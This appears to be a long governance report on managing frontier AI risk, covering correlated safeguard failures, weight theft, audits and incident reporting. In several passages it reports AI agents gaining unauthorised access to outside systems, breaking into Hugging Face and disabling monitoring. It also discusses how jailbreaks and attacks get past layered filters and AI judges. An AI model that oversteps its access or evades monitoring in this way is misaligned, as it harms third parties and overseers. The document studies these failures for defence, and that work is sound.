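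Engineers have known for decades that independently written programs can share the same faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Nogueira and colleagues later found the same pattern in code from twelve AI models. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

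Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action fail together. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time, as in the worked example.

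Pairing a judge with a different kind of check worked much better. Fixed rules that looked for patterns in the text missed 13.4% on their own. The rules and a judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. This supports combining different kinds of controls, but nobody in the experiment adapted their attacks to the checks. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

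A control's own score can also be a poor guide to what it adds to other controls. Yang found that an extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing new when the rule layer was combined with three AI judges. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself but caught a few that the judges had missed. Changing whether referring an action to a human counted as stopping it also reversed five of the study's conclusions. In a gap table, referral should count as a success only if the company can show that its reviewers respond in time.

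Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards on two older models with public weights. In every comparison precise enough to be conclusive, the combined safeguards let through more attacks than tests of each safeguard alone had predicted. They also wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. The safeguards' failures overlapped, in large part because some harmful requests were easier to get answered whatever the defence. Where that is the cause, buying a different filter may not help much, and the developer might do better to reduce the model's knowledge of the subject or restrict access to it.

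### What one stolen copy does to the total

The calculation for ordinary access assumes that everyone uses the company's service. Some developers state this assumption. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, says its measures against misuse assume that nobody has breached the security of its development environment, and Stelling and colleagues gave it partial credit for saying so.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the weights and publishes them, and that a public copy would lead to 200 more attempts in the following year. Once someone has retrained the copy, none of the three layers protects it, so the expected number of successes is:

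0.01 × 200 = 2 a year

If the product's layers fail independently, a theft that will probably never happen adds five times as much risk in this example as all the misuse of the public product. Improving the filter or the monitoring would not change the theft figure. That figure counts only the first year's attempts, but the stolen copy would stay in circulation. If the copy remained useful for three years, the expected number for each year's risk of theft would be 6.

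### Comparing two remedies

Now suppose the company can afford only one improvement. Better account monitoring would halve that layer's failure rate, from 40% to 20%. Stricter control of the weights would halve the yearly chance of theft. The better choice depends on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Total now | Reduction from better monitoring | Reduction from stricter control of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
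| **Layers fail independently; 1% chance of theft** | 2.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Filter fails half the time after refusal fails; 1% chance of theft** | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| **The same filter; 5% chance of theft** | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| **The same filter; 1% chance of theft, but the thief keeps the copy and makes only five attempts** | 4.05 | 2 | 0.025 |

Controlling the weights is the better choice in the first and third rows, and monitoring is better in the second and fourth. The company therefore can't use the calculation to choose a remedy until it knows more about the filter and the likely thieves. Testing the filter on requests that have already got past the refusal would take days and could show whether the first row is realistic, so it makes sense to do that before spending a year's budget on either remedy.

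The company should also weigh cost, which the table leaves out. If better monitoring cost a tenth as much as stricter control of the weights, it could be the better purchase even in the third row. The company should also prefer a remedy that helps in several rows of the gap table. Stricter control of the weights, for example, would reduce the risk from cybercriminals and hostile states as well as from the amateur.

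### Unknown probabilities

No company knows how many people will try to misuse its model next year, so the best response is to estimate a range and check whether the decision changes within it. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts discuss and revise their answers. A computer then runs the calculation many times with values drawn from the revised ranges. This shows which uncertain number affects the result most, and therefore where another test would be most useful. Building one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

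Evidence from red-teaming can replace some of the guesses. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) record how long skilled testers need to get each dangerous answer, then add time for the delays that account bans would cause. They compare the total with how long a would-be attacker is likely to persist. If safeguards add six months of work and few amateurs would persist for more than one month, the remaining risk is low even though the safeguards are not perfect.

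Some risks can't be estimated even as a rough range, such as the chance that an insider already works for a foreign state. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends tracking important risks even when nobody can yet measure them. The gap table should list such risks as "unknown". Entering zero would remove the risk from the total, and entering "low" would hide the lack of evidence.

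### Controls that nobody attacked

"We have had no incidents" may mean that a control works, that nobody has tried to beat it, or that someone has and the company didn't notice. This statement is grade 3 at best on the scale above.

Passing a formal test may also be weak evidence. If none of sixty attempts succeeds, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A second layer's failure rate is even harder to measure, because it depends only on the attempts that get past the first. If six of the sixty got past the model's refusal and the filter caught all six, the filter's failure rate on such attempts could still be as high as 39%. In the worked example, that would mean about three successful misuses a year.

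Testers can get better evidence by attacking the second layer directly, either with the first layer switched off or with requests that already get past it. They should also vary the style of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that one safeguard, a separate AI model that classifies requests and answers, cut the success rate of an automated attack from 74% to 3%. A different kind of attack with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded 19% of the time, so a company that had used only the first attack would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about six.

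Tests cannot reproduce some conditions of a real attack. NIST notes that a developer may lack the attackers' time, resources or specialist knowledge, and that a fully realistic test could be dangerous or unethical. The reviewer should record these limits beside the grade so readers can see which parts of the attack nobody tested.

### Rare disasters

An average can make very different risks look the same. The theft in the example has a 99% chance of adding no successes in a year and a 1% chance of adding 200, which averages to two a year. A filter that let through two people every year would have the same average. The company could learn from the filter's failures and fix it, but a theft might come without warning, and the company might not be able to take back what was stolen.

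The most severe outcomes need their own risk limit. US aviation rules, which Murray and colleagues cite as a model, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The European Commission's Code leaves developers to define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk instead of setting a number. These criteria include a safety margin for errors in testing, later gains in capability and safeguards that stop working.

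Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates total harm when a few extreme events cause most of it, and they recommend modelling those events separately. A developer could do this by working out what would have to go wrong for a misuse attempt to kill thousands of people, then requiring at least two different kinds of control, each with grade 5 evidence, along each path to that outcome. The developer could apply this rule without knowing whether the yearly probability is one in a thousand or one in a million.

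### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Critics have good reason to distrust figures like 0.4 a year. Nobody has counted the attempts, the failure rates come from artificial tests, and a small change in one assumption multiplied the answer by ten. A company under pressure to release a model could adjust its guesses until the total fell below its limit. Executives might then accept the number, even though they would have questioned the same judgement in words.

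Murray and colleagues reply that words such as "significantly" are much harder to prove wrong than numbers. If a company predicts that a model will increase damage from cyberattacks tenfold and no increase appears, it has a clear reason to revisit its assumptions. To test whether a reviewer could challenge individual estimates, they secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they gave a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person in a field with many past attacks for comparison. An expert on biological weapons would have far less evidence to draw on.

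The reply is persuasive about the inputs to an estimate but less so about the total. A colleague can dispute a stated 5% failure rate for the filter, or point out that the calculation treats the layers as independent, but can do neither if the company says only that its safeguards are "robust". However, this only helps if other people can see the assumptions. In a November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not include their complete risk models or lists of scenarios.

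The sensible compromise is to use numbers to rank remedies and find weak assumptions, without presenting the total as a measurement. A range such as "between 0.4 and 4, depending mainly on whether the filter and the refusal fail together" represents the uncertainty better than either figure alone and identifies what the company should test next. The European Commission accepts estimates in words, numbers or both, so developers have no legal reason to give a more precise figure than their evidence supports.

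### Deciding what to do about the remaining risk

Barrett and colleagues list four responses to a serious risk: reduce it, avoid it, transfer it or accept it. Reducing it means adding or strengthening a control. Avoiding it means not building the model, not releasing it or leaving out the dangerous ability. Transferring it usually means insurance, which is a poor response to misuse risks because a payment can compensate the developer but can't undo deaths from a weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also notes that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether.

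Accepting a risk is reasonable when the remaining harm is small, when the burden of further protection would far outweigh its benefit, or when similar help is already freely available. Avoiding a launch delay is not a sufficient reason on its own. Under the European Commission's Code, a developer may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add protection, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risks again.

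The Code also requires the developer to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For the amateur's row, these might be a published jailbreak that gets past both the refusal and the filter, or a test showing that the new model gives much better laboratory advice than the old one. Near misses should also prompt a review. For example, the developer should reassess the theft cell if a thief failed to steal the weights only because their laptop ran out of storage.

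Because remedies take time to work, Clymer and colleagues propose acting before the estimated risk reaches the company's limit. If the limit is five successes a year, the estimate is rising by one each month, and a fix takes a month, the company has to start the fix when the estimate reaches four. If it waits until the estimate reaches five, it will spend the next month above its limit.

### Why a general security certificate may leave these risks uncovered

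Many developers hold general security credentials. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's findings on a service company's controls. Both can provide useful evidence about passwords, software updates and access records, often at grade 3, but they can still leave most of the gap table empty.

The company helps choose the scope of a certificate, which might cover the systems that hold customer data but not the research cluster where engineers train new models. The reviewer should read the scope statement before giving the company any credit for the certificate.

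The assessment also doesn't normally start from the attackers in a threat profile. An assessor may confirm that the company identifies its risks and operates the controls it selected, without judging whether those controls would stop a criminal gang with a million dollars or a state's intelligence service. The same controls might protect a payroll database from these attackers but fail to protect model weights.

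General security standards aim mainly to keep unauthorised people out and to keep systems running, so they largely don't cover misuse through ordinary access. Every certified control could work perfectly while a paying customer used a jailbreak to get help with a pathogen, because the login would be valid, the encryption would work and no confidential file would leave the company.

Finally, a certificate describes a past period, and models change quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes from other industries that one-off certification is not enough for systems that keep changing, and that skilled testers should look for unexpected failures as well as work through a checklist. It also cites the history of financial auditing to warn that attention to procedure can distract from larger problems.

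For each control the assessor examined, the reviewer can enter the evidence behind the certificate in the relevant cell, with its scope, date and grade. If a cell relies on the certificate alone, the control still needs to be tested against the attacker named in that row.

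## Who owns the review, who decides and what is recorded

Retesting a control may reveal a gap that is expensive to fix, so a company should settle beforehand who judges the result and who can delay a release because of it. Large companies in other industries usually divide this work among four groups. Here is how they might handle the rule that two people must approve any transfer of model weights:

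| Group | Job | Work on the two-approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Teams that run controls** | Build and operate controls, and report failures | Maintain the approval system and log every transfer |
| **Risk function** | Set requirements and challenge the evidence | Ask whether the rule would stop a corrupt administrator, and order a test |
| **Internal audit** | Check the work of both groups and report to the board | Examine a sample of transfers, and check that risk staff followed up failed tests |
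| **Board** | Approve limits on risk and hold executives to them | Ask why three emergency copies had only one approval |

Risk staff can help design a control, but internal auditors should not, because they would later have to judge their own work. A start-up too small for four separate groups can still ask an engineer who didn't build a control to test it, and hire an outside firm for the audit.

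According to Kodama and Chen, the EU Code requires signatories to give risk staff enough resources, keep them independent and reward them for estimating risk correctly. A bonus tied to the launch date would work against all three requirements.

### When the release team accepts its own risk

The team that wants to release a model knows it best and should supply much of the evidence. But it is poorly suited to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, because it gains from the launch while other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose a fix would delay a launch by a week, cost $5 million in sales, and remove a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage to other people. The expected benefit of waiting is $10 million, but the team's budget would show only the $5 million in lost sales.

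A launch date can also weaken the evidence. Even an honest team may stop testing after the first good result, blame a failed test on the test itself, or request an exception in the final week, when a refusal would be most disruptive.

Giving the decision to the risk function would create the opposite bias, since its staff would be blamed for a disaster but lose little from a needless delay. The release team should make a proposal, the risk function should give a written opinion, and an executive who answers for both safety and revenue should decide. If the executive overrules the risk function, the board should see the proposal and the opinion before the release, because it can't undo what users have already done with the model.

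### A proposal for internal audit

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) adapt methods that banks and listed companies already use. They found little evidence that outside checks on AI developers covered governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. The EU Code requires a signatory to make someone responsible for checking its risk management and reporting to the board, but the company can choose who.

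The proposal sets out four design choices:

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | The model, the systems around it, the company's governance, or all three | Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest |
| **Sourcing** | In-house staff, an outside firm, or an internal head of audit who brings in specialists | Outsiders can look more independent, but they need access to company secrets |
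| **Frequency** | Yearly, every three or six months, when something happens, or continuously | Frequent audits are more current but take up safety staff's time |
| **Access** | Organisation charts and policies, procedures, interviews and incident records, or technical data | More access supports firmer conclusions but creates more ways for secrets to leak |

Audits differ in scope. An audit of the model might check how reliably its filters block dangerous answers. An audit of the surrounding systems would cover access controls, monitoring and incident response. A governance audit would establish who can approve a release. Governance audits cost the least, but they can miss technical failures. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but it left known software flaws unpatched and attackers used them.

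**In-house or outside auditors.** In-house auditors know the company's systems and can work without sending sensitive data elsewhere, but outsiders may accuse the company of reviewing its own work. If the company recruits auditors from its safety teams, it also has to stop them from auditing controls they recently helped design. An outside firm can start quickly, but it may have a conflict of interest if it also wants to sell the company consultancy. The arrangement can change as a company grows. Between 2018 and 2024, Monzo, a British bank, moved from fully outsourced audit to a mix of outside and in-house auditors, and then to a largely in-house team.

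Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who hires specialists for particular jobs. This suits work on model weights, because the company can keep the most sensitive evidence with its own auditors. It also requires clear agreement about who owns each finding, or the internal and external auditors may each leave the follow-up to the other.

Yearly audits are normal for high-risk areas in other industries. But major AI models come out about every 110 days by the proposal's estimate, so three could be released between yearly audits. A rapid review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks, about half the gap between releases. Automated checks of access logs can run all the time, but someone then has to audit the checking software. A sensible mix would be yearly audits of governance, automated checks of access, and rapid reviews after incidents.

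Auditors can judge whether a control is well designed from policies and procedures alone, but they need interviews, incident records and technical data to judge whether it works. To reduce the risk of leaks, the proposal would vary access by role, set time limits, and have auditors examine the most sensitive material in monitored "clean rooms". Auditors who still can't see enough should say that they offer only limited assurance, and explain why. Auditors will rarely need a copy of the weights to check how well the company protects them, and another copy would itself need protection.

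Gomez and colleagues based the ratings behind these recommendations on their own judgement, not on a trial at a developer. Reporting to the board gives auditors little independence if the company's founders control the board. Directors can strengthen the auditors' independence by keeping for themselves the power to hire, pay and dismiss the head of audit.

### One finding from discovery to closure

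Suppose the staff handbook lets only 12 named people use the helpful-only version of a model, and a tester tries to reach it from an ordinary researcher's account. The company might handle the finding like this:

| Date | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| **2 March** | The tester gets in, and the on-call engineer blocks every staff account outside the list of 12 | Time, account, proof of access, temporary restriction |
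| **3 March** | The risk function rates the finding severe and gives the head of infrastructure security 30 days to fix it | Rating and reasons, owner, deadline of 2 April |
| **24 March** | The owner's team builds the rule into the software | The change and who made it |
| **26 March** | A second tester finds that staff accounts fail, but an automated account for overnight jobs still works | Failed retest; the finding stays open |
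| **1 April** | The owner needs until June to replace the automated account, and a named executive accepts the risk until 30 June | Signed acceptance with conditions |
| **18 June** | The replacement is ready, and testers fail to get in by either route | Passed retest; the risk function closes the finding |

The engineer restricts access before anyone has agreed on severity, because a day's inconvenience for researchers matters little if the finding is serious. The severity rating should depend on the possible harm and how easily someone could cause it. If the cost of the fix influences the rating, problems that are expensive to fix will tend to be rated too low.

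The owner doesn't close the finding, and the retest does more than repeat the original attempt. If the second tester had tried only a researcher's account, the company would have closed the finding in March with the second route still open.

The executive's acceptance should describe the gap, the estimated residual risk, any objections, and the protection in place until the fix is ready. In this case, staff might review every overnight job that uses the model. Because a temporary exception can easily become permanent, the acceptance should also have an expiry date that the software enforces. The automated account would then stop working on 30 June unless the executive signs again.

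Directors should see how many risk acceptances are open and how old they are. Forty accepted risks may each be small, but an attacker might be able to combine several. A second renewal is a good point to require the board's approval, because by then the company has missed its own deadline twice.

### What should reopen a review

A finding can stay closed while the facts behind the decision change. These events should reopen the relevant part of a review:

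- **A stronger model:** a new release, further training, or better supporting software for an existing model.
- **A new access route:** a cloud partner, a tool that lets the model act online, wider permissions for staff, or publication of the weights.
- **An incident or near miss:** including one at another developer with similar controls.
- **New evidence:** a published jailbreak, a failed test, or a change in what public models can do.
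- **A change in law or guidance:** including a court decision on what an existing duty means.
- **A change in the company:** a merger, a new supplier, or the departure of a control's owner.

Each type of event that triggers a review needs someone who would hear of it. Lawyers will notice a new statute, but they may not know that engineers have given a model access to the payroll system. A company can set up its software to require a risk review before any model receives a new permission.

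OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet its duties in California and the EU, sets out when it will update its risk reports. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update the report if it has good reason to think its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. Its examples of such reasons are further training, new uses and serious incidents. It also decides every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report.

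At the six-month check, OpenAI doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. This exception is too broad by itself, since a published jailbreak can raise the risk from an unchanged model. The separate duty to respond when the grounds for acceptance no longer hold should cover that case, but only if someone connects the jailbreak to the earlier decision. Another exception applies if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The release could be delayed, so the company should set a date on which that exception ends.

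### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide

METR lists internal and external oversight among the common elements of developers' safety policies. The companies differ in who makes the decision.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of the OpenAI Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The people who want to release a model can therefore overrule the advisers, and effective oversight depends largely on whether the committee sees the disagreement in time.

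The 2026 governance framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI makes deployment decisions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. A rewrite could change who makes these decisions without changing the text OpenAI publishes to comply with California law.

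Responsibility is also divided between companies in the OpenAI group. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the EU Code. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for the purposes of the Code. A reviewer should check that these directors receive test results early enough to object to a release, and that engineers elsewhere in the group are required to act on an objection.

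By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before wider release. For Astra, OpenAI also required alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, before wider use by staff.

These reviews come at sensible points, because each move gives a model more access. But OpenAI says only that the conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Review with the group should be compulsory for a model near the Critical threshold. The May framework also covers internal use in only some cases, mainly where a model might get around oversight. California could more easily enforce OpenAI's promise to review every move to staff use if the promise were in that framework.

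OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* eight days after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. The paper argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

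Even an imperfect safety case can be useful. Each assumption in it, such as the one about internet access that failed in September, should have an owner, a test that could prove it false, and an instruction to stop the run if the assumption fails. The safety case then helps both the engineer on call and the executive who approved it.

Anthropic has relied more on named people. Under the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. If they decided to proceed, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. A reviewer should confirm each of these roles in the current version, 3.4. After OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails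 prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Someone who didn't build the guardrails should challenge an argument like that.

Google has relied more on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, plans for handling a dangerous capability went to corporate councils such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council for approval. Google has since revised the framework, most recently in April 2026. Councils have more expertise than two executives, but when a dozen people approve a decision, it is harder to hold any of them responsible. Recording each member's vote and reasons would help. Anthropic's arrangement concentrated responsibility in two named decision-makers, but one of them also ran the business.

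### Incident-reporting deadlines

Decisions have to come much faster after an incident. Kodama and Chen give these deadlines for California, New York and the EU:

| Rules | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| **California** | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| **New York, from 2027** | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
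| **EU Code** | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| **EU Code** | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| **EU Code** | A death | 10 days |
| **EU Code** | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Illinois has its own reporting duty, and the company should take the deadline for its register from the enacted text. California's 24-hour report goes to a suitable authority, such as the police, and its 15-day report goes to the Office of Emergency Services. Reports under the Code go to the European AI Office. While an incident remains unresolved, the Code also requires an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. The company must keep the documents for at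 least five years.

Suppose that in 2027 a developer learns at 6 p.m. on a Friday that its model has disabled hospitals in several countries and put patients in danger. If all three deadlines are counted from that moment, California's falls at 6 p.m. on Saturday, the EU's at 6 p.m. on Sunday and New York's at 6 p.m. on Monday. The developer would miss the first two if it waited for its lawyers to return on Monday morning.

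The developer therefore needs someone on call at all times who can file a report without first reaching the chief executive, and a deputy for that person. Lawyers should work out in advance which events must be reported in each jurisdiction, and prepare forms for a first report that separate known facts from open questions. Customers who build products on the model need to know how to report problems to the developer. The developer could test these arrangements with a drill that starts on a Friday evening.

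The person on call also needs a rule for uncertain cases. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm makes stopping the default, so nobody has to prove an incident is real before acting. Under a similar rule for reporting, the company would send a first report if it hadn't ruled out a reportable incident by, say, six hours before the deadline.

California's 15-day period starts at discovery, which can be hard to date. OpenAI staff noticed an unauthorised message board in late May, seven weeks before the company linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's timeline, an internal alert started the July investigation. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead reports that OpenAI said it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. A shared log of who noticed what,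 and when, would help settle such a dispute.

OpenAI has one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents. An agent that breaks into another company's servers could fall under both, so the plans should name one person to lead the response in such cases.

### Protection for employees who raise concerns

Employees may know about a danger that was never recorded in the incident log, perhaps because a manager decided it didn't matter. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who assess or manage catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The company must send whoever made the report monthly updates on its investigation, so the reporting system has to carry messages both ways without revealing a name.

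California protects those same risk staff when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Other employees in California have a more general protection for reporting violations of the law. An infrastructure engineer who reported a dangerous but lawful practice might have neither protection. SB 53 narrows this gap because a large developer that breaks its own safety framework also breaks the law, so the general protection covers employees who report it. A company can close the rest of the gap by offering all staff and contractors the same reporting channel and promise against retaliation.

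Signatories to the EU Code promise not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities, and must tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also protected employees whose contracts fall under EU law. The European AI Office takes reports through an online tool.

With the board's agreement, a reviewer can test the internal channel by filing a harmless report about an invented problem and timing how long it takes to reach someone senior. The test should include a report about the person who normally receives reports, since that one has to go to someone else.

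### What to publish and what to write down

The simplest test for a redaction in a published safety framework is whether the missing words would help an attacker. By that standard, a company can justify redacting the layout of its key-management system. It may also be able to justify redacting a control's most recent test failure, but only until it fixes the problem.

OpenAI has accepted some useful limits on redaction in an agreement with Apollo Research, one of the outside groups assessing its models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish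 it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. A company could apply similar terms to its own public summaries by letting the head of internal audit state whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's view.

A developer's lawyers have a reason to prefer that it record little. The California complaint alleges that OpenAI developed dangerous models "knowingly", and a signed acceptance of a known gap is evidence that the developer knew about it. Problems that a developer publishes can also be used against it. The Associated Press reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents could disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

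Saying little has not protected OpenAI from legal action. California Attorney General Bonta's office demanded documents at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, California Department of Justice, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", which the lawsuit treats as obstruction. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and has worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet decided whether candour helped or hurt the company.

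The record of a review should state what the company knew, how confident it was, which options it considered and why it chose one. It should leave out jokes, guesses about blame and legal conclusions by people who aren't lawyers. Once an investigation begins, nobody should delete or rewrite any part of the record. Sending every sensitive discussion through a lawyer is a poor alternative. US courts often protect requests for legal advice from disclosure, but they generally don't protect the underlying facts. Involving a lawyer can also keep a finding from the engineers who need it.

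A record of an executive's decision to accept a risk may hurt the company in court if the decision was reckless. If the decision was reasonable, the record may be the best proof of that, because it shows what the executive knew at the time. The next reviewer also needs the record, because without it they can't tell whether an executive accepted the risk of an open gap or everyone forgot about it.

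## Checks by auditors, evaluators and governments

A well-written safety report could make weak controls look much like excellent ones. An outside reviewer can help readers tell the difference, but only if the reviewer sees the evidence behind the report and gains nothing from a favourable result. Internal auditors see that evidence, but they work for the company they are judging.

Preparing for an outside review can also expose mistakes, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. In July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. It had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but missed some. In August, staff found the missed transcripts while collecting material to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models,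 and this led them to a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### What outsiders need to see

The access a reviewer needs depends on the question:

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| **Does the company follow its published framework?** | The unredacted framework, approval records, and interviews with staff who run the controls |
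| **What can the model do?** | A version without refusals or filters, and a large computing budget |
| **Do the safeguards stop misuse?** | The ordinary product, and each layer of protection separately |
| **Does monitoring miss misbehaviour by internal models?** | Logs from training, testing and everyday staff use |
| **Are the weights secure?** | Permission to try to steal a dummy file, but no copy of the weights |
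| **Do redactions hide anything important?** | The published and unredacted versions of the report |

Anthropic provided the last kind of access in 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report.

The reviewer should also choose which records to examine. If a reviewer picks 300 transcripts at random and finds no misbehaviour, the true rate is probably below 1%. Reviewers can't infer much about the rest if the company picks the 300. Even a random sample is a poor way to find rare incidents, and a rate just under 1% across 481 million transcripts would still mean nearly 5 million with misbehaviour, so reviewers also need to run their own targeted searches.

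### The Illinois audit

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly set out the terms in section 10(d) of its bill. These are the terms in the engrossed text, which predates the governor's signature, so a developer should check them against the signed Act before hiring anyone:

- **Scope:** The auditor checks compliance with section 10, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, public statements and redactions.
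- **Competence:** The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety.
- **Independence:** Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.
- **Access:** The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking or insist that the auditor work on site.
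- **Findings:** The auditor must judge whether the developer substantially complied, explain material deviations, and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.
- **Publication:** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

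The duty to report incidents is in section 15, which is outside the scope of the audit. An auditor would check whether the framework describes how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, but wouldn't have to check whether the developer reported them on time. A developer can ask the auditor to check both.

An auditor can hold a developer only to the commitments the developer has made. If a developer commits in its framework to testing its two-person approval rule every three months, the auditor would report a missed test, but might find nothing wrong if the developer had committed only to "regular" tests.

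Redactions could hide some of the most important findings. A developer may redact to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. State officials can request the report, but the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds. The public, and perhaps the state, might therefore never learn that a control on the model weights is weak. OpenAI's terms allow Apollo Research to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Similar terms would reduce this problem.

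The independence rules also let the developer choose its auditor and replace a strict one the following year. The developer could reassure readers by publishing a reason whenever it changes auditors.

### California's register of auditors

California has regulated AI auditors but does not require audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the state can't expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework".

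Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with California law will have to register with the state from 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may also seek a voluntary state credential as an Independent Verification Organization. Developers don't have to hire either kind of auditor, though an audit can help reduce their legal liability for harm. On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed an order that moved some deadlines forward by about a year.

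California's independence test for auditors is broader than Illinois's. Auditors must decline work if any financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to the audit who held material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. A developer that must comply in both states could save trouble by choosing an auditor who meets California's rules from the start.

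### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed outside findings so far come from voluntary reviews. In early 2026, METR piloted a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August.

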